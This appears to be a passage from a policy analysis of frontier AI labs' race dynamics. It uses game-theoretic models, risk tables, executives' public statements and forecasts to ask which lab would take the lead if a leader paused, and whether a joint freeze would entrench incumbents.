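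Spending data excludes companies that download a model and run it themselves. Airbnb and DoorDash told the House investigators that they had paid nothing to any Chinese developer. Free use benefits these companies, but it makes it harder for developers to turn popularity into a lead. Alibaba earns nothing from Airbnb's 80,000 daily exchanges, so this use doesn't help fund the chips needed to train a better Qwen. The new licences for large users are an attempt to change this. The chairmen also describe state funds and subsidised computing that keep Chinese developers going despite heavy losses.

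Open-weight models can still affect who leads by taking revenue from the companies in front. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its business. A leader that paused could lose customers to either company, as well as losing the frontier to OpenAI.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen want a national effort to build American open-weight models and a ban on Chinese ones in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Their security concern doesn't depend on China taking the lead. Anyone can strip the safeguards from a published model with a few thousand dollars of computing, so dangerous abilities can spread within months of a closed lab developing them.

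## Whether one firm or several would fill the gap

When a leader pauses, its rivals may speed up to take first place, carry on as before, or slow down because the race has become less urgent. Their choice affects how soon another lab takes the lead and whether one lab or several gain what the leader gave up. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, analyzes the case of three competing labs.

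### What a lab gains by hurrying

The three labs are identical and go through the same takeoff period as the two countries in Gan's earlier model. The takeoff ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses at the start what share of its compute goes to capability research and keeps that share fixed. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. With half the compute in capability research, the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan takes both figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and calls them illustrative.

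Each lab tries to maximise

**(chance of avoiding catastrophe) × (discount for delay) × (B + Π × p)**

B is what the lab will be worth regardless of who leads commercially, Π is an extra prize for commercial leadership, and p is the lab's chance of winning it. In the main case, Π is three times B. A catastrophe at any lab reduces both B and Π to zero for every lab.

The chance of winning depends on T, the number of months a lab takes to finish the takeoff, compared with the other labs' times:

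**p = e^(−κT) ÷ (the sum of e^(−κT) over all the labs)**

The sensitivity κ sets how much a head start is worth. Gan uses 0.075 per month because, at that value, competing labs would choose to put half their compute into research.

Finishing a month sooner brings a lab its money earlier and improves its odds of winning the prize. It also makes a catastrophe more likely, but much of the loss would fall on the other labs, and a selfish lab ignores that part. In the main case, a competing lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. (A cumulative hazard of H means a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H), so a hazard of 1.39 means a 75 percent probability.) If the three labs decided together, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough. Competition for the prize accounts for 0.075 of the 0.083.

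### When one lab of three almost stops

The table gives the other two labs' best response if one lab cuts its research share and commits to the lower figure. It also gives the resulting risk, and the risk if a common rule held all three labs to the same low share.

| First lab's research share | The other two labs' share | Catastrophe risk, first lab acting alone | Catastrophe risk, common rule |
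|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Even when the first of three equal labs almost stops, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. Risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the common rule achieves. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, the rivals then finish the takeoff in about 20 months instead of 18.

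The rivals slow down a little because each now has a nearly even chance of winning. They have more to lose from a catastrophe, and another month's lead would help them less.

Most of the 18-point drop in risk comes from the pause itself, regardless of how the rivals respond. Under the model's assumptions, each lab's own research produces a third of the danger, so when one lab nearly stops, most of its third disappears. That alone would lower the risk to about 61 percent with both rivals still at full speed. The other 4 points come from the rivals slowing down. If all the danger came from the most capable AI model, as in the replaceability premise, the risk would fall only to about 71 percent.

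Rivals could also speed up. Gan shows that when one of three labs holds back slightly, the others speed up if the prize is less than three times B and slow down if it is more. In the main case, the prize is exactly three times B, but Gan assumes this ratio because nobody has measured it for real labs.

The model can't identify which lab would take the lead after a pause, because its labs are identical and none starts ahead. The labs also can't change their plans when a rival stops. The model is more useful for estimating how little one lab pausing alone might change the others' incentives.

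### Fewer labs, or no secrets

Gan also varies the number of competing labs.

| Labs | Research share | Length of takeoff | Catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

In the model, going from three labs to two slows the race far more than having one of three almost stop, though both leave two active competitors. This is because each lab's research produces an equal share of the danger, and with two labs that share is half instead of a third, so each has more reason to be careful. Gan also considers a version in which each lab adds a fixed amount of danger. In that version, two labs on their own would choose about 35 percent, the same as the rivals of a lab that has almost stopped. The 11 percent in the table is therefore a poor forecast of what a pause would achieve.

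According to Gan's summary, the related model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), finds that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. In Gan's own model, each new lab brings its own chips. If a paused leader keeps its chips, they leave the race, which is closer to Gan's model. If it gives them back and its rivals rent them, fewer firms share the same pool, which is closer to the other model.

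If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead by hurrying, so the labs in Gan's model would slow to the pace of the common rule, putting 0.06 percent of their compute into research. There would also be no successor to the leader, because all the labs would share one frontier. In practice, however, open releases come months late, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what a lab publishes.

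### How two rivals would split the prize

The contest formula gives a rough answer to whether one firm or several would gain from a pause. Suppose the leader pauses and two rivals remain, one of which will finish a month before the other. At a sensitivity of 0.075, the earlier lab's odds are e^0.075 to 1, or 1.08 to 1, so their chances are about 52 and 48 percent. If they are twelve months apart, the odds are 2.46 to 1, or about 71 and 29 percent.

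The dates in the model are fixed, so the lab with a one-month lead is certain to finish first. It still has only a 52 percent chance of becoming the commercial leader. Customers can wait a month for the other product or switch to it later. One rival can therefore hold the frontier while two or more compete on nearly equal terms for the paused leader's business.

The same formula suggests that a short pause would only slightly reduce the leader's chance of the prize. If three labs are level and one loses three months, its chance falls from 33 to 28.5 percent, and each rival's rises to about 36. A six-week pause, as long as Anthropic's pretraining delay, would lower the lab's chance by 2.4 percentage points. But these results depend on the chosen sensitivity. If the sensitivity were doubled, a three-month delay would reduce the lab's chance to 24 percent.

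### Rivals that react to each other

Rivals can see some of what a paused leader is doing and respond. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies this in a game between two firms, each of which can change its speed at any time, from a full stop to full speed. Safety knowledge advances steadily by itself, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. When the better of the two firms' models gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

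In this game, pacing means the firm behind always races, while the firm in front goes a certain distance beyond safety and then waits until safety or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level, both pause if they are not too far ahead of safety. So the follower can catch up with a paused leader without passing it.

Whether this is better for the firms than racing depends on the risk. If the chance of disaster is constant whenever the frontier is ahead of safety, two level firms on the edge of safety do better by pacing together when

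**yearly disaster rate > (1 − g) × profit growth**

where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed, and profit growth is the yearly rate at which both firms' profits would rise if both raced. If profits would grow by 20 percent a year and safety advances at half speed, pacing pays when the disaster rate is above 10 percent a year. These numbers are invented.

Firms may not pace themselves even when pacing would be better for both. Fudenberg and Koh find that at low risk, both firms racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by changing course alone, while pacing from a tied position does not last. At high risk, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, both are possible and each firm's choice depends on what it expects from the other, so this is the range where a credible promise to follow a pause could matter.

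Pacing is harder when firms can hide their models. A firm whose progress becomes visible only after a delay can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive. OpenAI and Anthropic have both kept strong models private for months. The game includes only two firms, so it leaves out a third lab that could pass both while they wait for safety work to catch up.

### Who has said they would slow down

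By 11 September 2026, Sam Altman had told OpenAI staff that the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading labs, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* adds that OpenAI might seek to coordinate with other labs, but that antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, could hinder this.

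Amodei's first essay on pacing came out the next day. Altman responded that OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators access, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). By 14 September, Altman had written that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before slowing down. The Next Web's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won’t wait for Congress to slow down AI* (2026) explains that OpenAI now writes a safety case, an argument for why a step is safe, before any training run that it expects to raise capability significantly. Altman also wrote that pacing does not mean stopping. He accepted that the change would have a drawback, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

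Google's side has been less specific. Demis Hassabis said the direction was right but the details needed refining, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), published on 13 September. Four days later, 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times story, reported that Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, called Amodei's proposal worth considering and said companies still needed to discuss how to carry it out. Hassabis is DeepMind's chairman, but Koray Kavukcuoglu runs the lab, so a commitment to slow down would have to come from Kavukcuoglu or Google itself.

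The same article describes an essay by two DeepMind researchers, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who found a worrying decline in how readable GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is. They think the industry can keep building more capable models if it designs them to stay transparent. A lab could meet that condition without slowing down.

Gibson (2026) reported on 14 September, in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, that Elon Musk had posted "Dario is right". The article mentions no commitment by SpaceXAI. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the employees' letter, but that doesn't commit the company to slowing down. akrolsmir reproduces one signer's comment that pacing works only if it is international.

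According to Favaro and Clark's essay, Anthropic's condition for slowing down is that the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably slow down too. Amodei says some forms of coordination would need government support because they are legally difficult.

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits each company to internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. Gan concludes that, in the model, the accord would not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much by speeding up as it would without the accord.

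None of these statements commits a lab to stopping if only one rival stops. In August, Anthropic kept going when OpenAI paused part of its research, and nobody has agreed to match Anthropic's six-week delay. The September statements are better evidence that the labs would join a general slowdown than that they would match one rival's pause.

### If the second lab also stops

If the leader pauses and the runner-up follows, the third lab takes the lead. Even a modest chance of this changes the forecast substantially. The next table assumes that Anthropic has paused and that there is a 30 percent chance OpenAI does the same. All the numbers are invented.

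| | Chance of taking over if OpenAI continues | Chance if OpenAI also pauses | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 70% | 0% | 49% |
| Google | 25% | 90% | 44.5% |
| Any other developer | 5% | 10% | 6.5% |

If OpenAI keeps working, it is nearly three times as likely as Google to take the lead, but accounting for the chance that it also pauses leaves it only slightly more likely. Predicting who would lead after a pause therefore requires examining Google almost as carefully as OpenAI.

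If the second lab also paused, it would take longer for another lab to reach the frontier, because the third lab has further to go. If Google paused too, the successor would come from Meta, SpaceXAI or the Chinese labs, all of which are months behind. A three-month pause might well end before any of them reached the frontier.

### Forecasts of first and second place

Early in 2026, FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* predicted that Anthropic would lead at the end of the year, with Google and OpenAI perhaps tied for second. The forecasting company ranked five labs from 1 to 5 on their models, data, compute, talent and use of AI to automate research. Google had the best average, but FutureSearch gave talent and automation more weight, so it chose Anthropic.

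The prediction about first place has held up so far, since Anthropic narrowly leads on most public measures, but the rankings behind it are fragile. FutureSearch doesn't publish its weights, so the middle column below gives talent and automation triple weight. The last column keeps equal weights but ranks compute by Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 instead of using FutureSearch's ranking.

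| Lab | FutureSearch's average rank | Talent and automation counted three times | Epoch's order for compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Anthropic | 2.6 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| OpenAI | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Meta | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.6 |

Triple weights give the same result as FutureSearch, with Anthropic first and the other two tied. Using Epoch's compute ranking instead produces a three-way tie, mostly because Epoch's median estimate puts OpenAI first, while FutureSearch had placed it fourth. Meta and xAI are well behind in all three versions.

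People in prediction markets usually bet on narrower questions, such as which company will have the top model on a particular leaderboard on a set date. The price of a bet serves as a rough probability. Most of that probability comes from futures in which nobody pauses, so it isn't a direct estimate of who would take over if the leader paused.

The chance of being second is also different from the chance of taking over. Suppose forecasters give Anthropic a 50 percent chance of being first at the end of the year, OpenAI 30 percent and Google 20 percent. If taking one lab away leaves the odds between the others unchanged, OpenAI's chance of finishing exactly second is

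**0.5 × 30/50 + 0.2 × 30/80 = 37.5 percent**

The first term covers the cases where Anthropic wins, and the second covers those where Google wins. If Anthropic dropped out, OpenAI's chance of finishing first would be 30/50, or 60 percent. OpenAI's chance of finishing second with Anthropic still in the race is lower because it excludes the cases where OpenAI wins.

Gan's contest formula also assumes unchanged odds, because it makes the odds between two labs depend only on their own arrival dates. A real pause could change those odds. If Anthropic left chips idle in Google's data centres, Google could use them but OpenAI couldn't. If Anthropic's researchers moved, they might prefer one rival to another. A forecast of second place also depends heavily on which lab happens to have released a model just before the deadline, while taking over the frontier depends on what the labs release over the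 following months.

A prediction market could take bets on which lab will have the most capable model six months after Anthropic announces a pause, and refund them if no pause happens.

### If Anthropic paused

OpenAI would be the most likely successor. Its best model is roughly level with Anthropic's on the ECI and ahead on GDPx, and it probably has at least as much research compute. It might need only weeks to take the lead, or no time at all if it has a better model that it hasn't released. Google is the main alternative. It is some way behind on most tests but releases models quickly, and it may have had more research compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025.

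Google would become the favourite if OpenAI also paused, or if one of OpenAI's new safety cases delayed a large training run. A Gemini model ranking first on several broad measures at once would also strongly favour Google, since a lead in coding alone is weaker evidence of general capability. A longer pause would help Google too, because Google could redirect the chips it rents to Anthropic, and because researchers who turned down OpenAI on safety grounds might be more willing to join DeepMind.

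The first successor might not stay in front for long. Completed leads on the ECI in 2025 averaged about 60 days, so a one-year pause could include around six. OpenAI and Google could easily alternate. In that case, each p_i in the cost formula is better read as the share of the pause that rival i spends in front, with later months weighted more heavily if the models are more dangerous by then.

### If OpenAI paused

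If OpenAI took the lead, which could happen with its next release, and then paused, Anthropic would be the clear favourite to replace it. Anthropic already has a model of about the same quality, and it has been much better at hiring OpenAI's engineers than OpenAI has been at hiring Anthropic's. Some of the chips that OpenAI gave up would belong to Microsoft and CoreWeave, which already supply Anthropic.

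Anthropic's pretraining delay is the main reason to doubt that it would fill the gap alone. If OpenAI took the lead in December and then paused, Anthropic's next generation of models would still be six weeks behind schedule, which would give Google an opening. Anthropic could decide to pause too, but its stated condition for doing so covers all developers at or near the frontier, so Google would have to slow down as well.

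If OpenAI paused while Anthropic was ahead, Anthropic would stay in first place. Google would become its nearest active rival, and Anthropic would have a larger margin over Google than it now has over OpenAI. Anthropic could use that margin to slow down, or keep it as a safer lead.

### If Google paused

Google held first place on the Artificial Analysis index for 12 days in the autumn of 2026. If it regained the lead and then paused, Anthropic and OpenAI would be about equally likely to replace it. The first to release its next major model would probably take the lead, so the two labs' release schedules would be better evidence of the next leader than their current scores.

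Anthropic's delay gives OpenAI a slight advantage in the winter of 2026–27. A longer pause by DeepMind could favour Anthropic, which already rents chips from Google and would be an obvious customer for DeepMind's idle ones. News that Google was renting out a large block of research chips could therefore change this ranking, depending on who was renting them.

If Google paused from third place, Anthropic and OpenAI would keep competing for the lead. The pause would matter mainly if both of them later stopped, because Google would no longer be close enough to take over quickly. The next successor might then be Meta, SpaceXAI or a Chinese lab.

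### Whether a joint freeze would protect the big labs

A joint pause would avoid handing the lead to a rival, but critics cited in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) argue that the biggest developers could tighten their hold on the industry if they slowed down together while smaller companies were still trying to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh also note warnings that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents and their profits. Karpf argues that every part of Amodei's plan benefits Anthropic, which wants the government to require its competitors to do the kind of testing and auditing it already does.

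The strength of this objection depends largely on how the freeze is designed. If the leaders stopped and smaller labs could continue up to their level, a lab 10 points behind on the ECI and gaining 14 points a year would catch up in 8.6 months, so the freeze would help it. If a speed limit instead halved everyone's pace to 7 points a year, the gap would stay at 10 points, but the smaller lab would take twice as long to match each level the leader reached, 17.1 months instead of 8.6.

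Gan's common rule is of the second kind because it sets the same research share for every lab and leaves their relative arrival dates unchanged. The model contains no newcomers, prices or customer demand, so it can't measure the harm to competition. Gan thinks the model supports treating safety and research-pacing standards differently from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't prove that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

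A freeze would also free up chips for serving customers. That could make AI cheaper for users, but it could also help the biggest labs undercut smaller ones while labs were not competing on research. Regulators could watch for this by tracking prices and long-term contracts during the freeze.

Musk's support doesn't fit the simplest version of the objection, because SpaceXAI has fallen behind and a speed limit would keep it behind. But endorsing an essay commits him to little, and SpaceX earns a large rent from Anthropic whichever company leads.

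Exempting smaller labs from the pause would answer much of the complaint about entrenchment, but an exempt lab that caught up with the paused leaders could then overtake them. To prevent that, the rules would have to bind each lab as it approached the leaders' level, just when it could start to compete with them.
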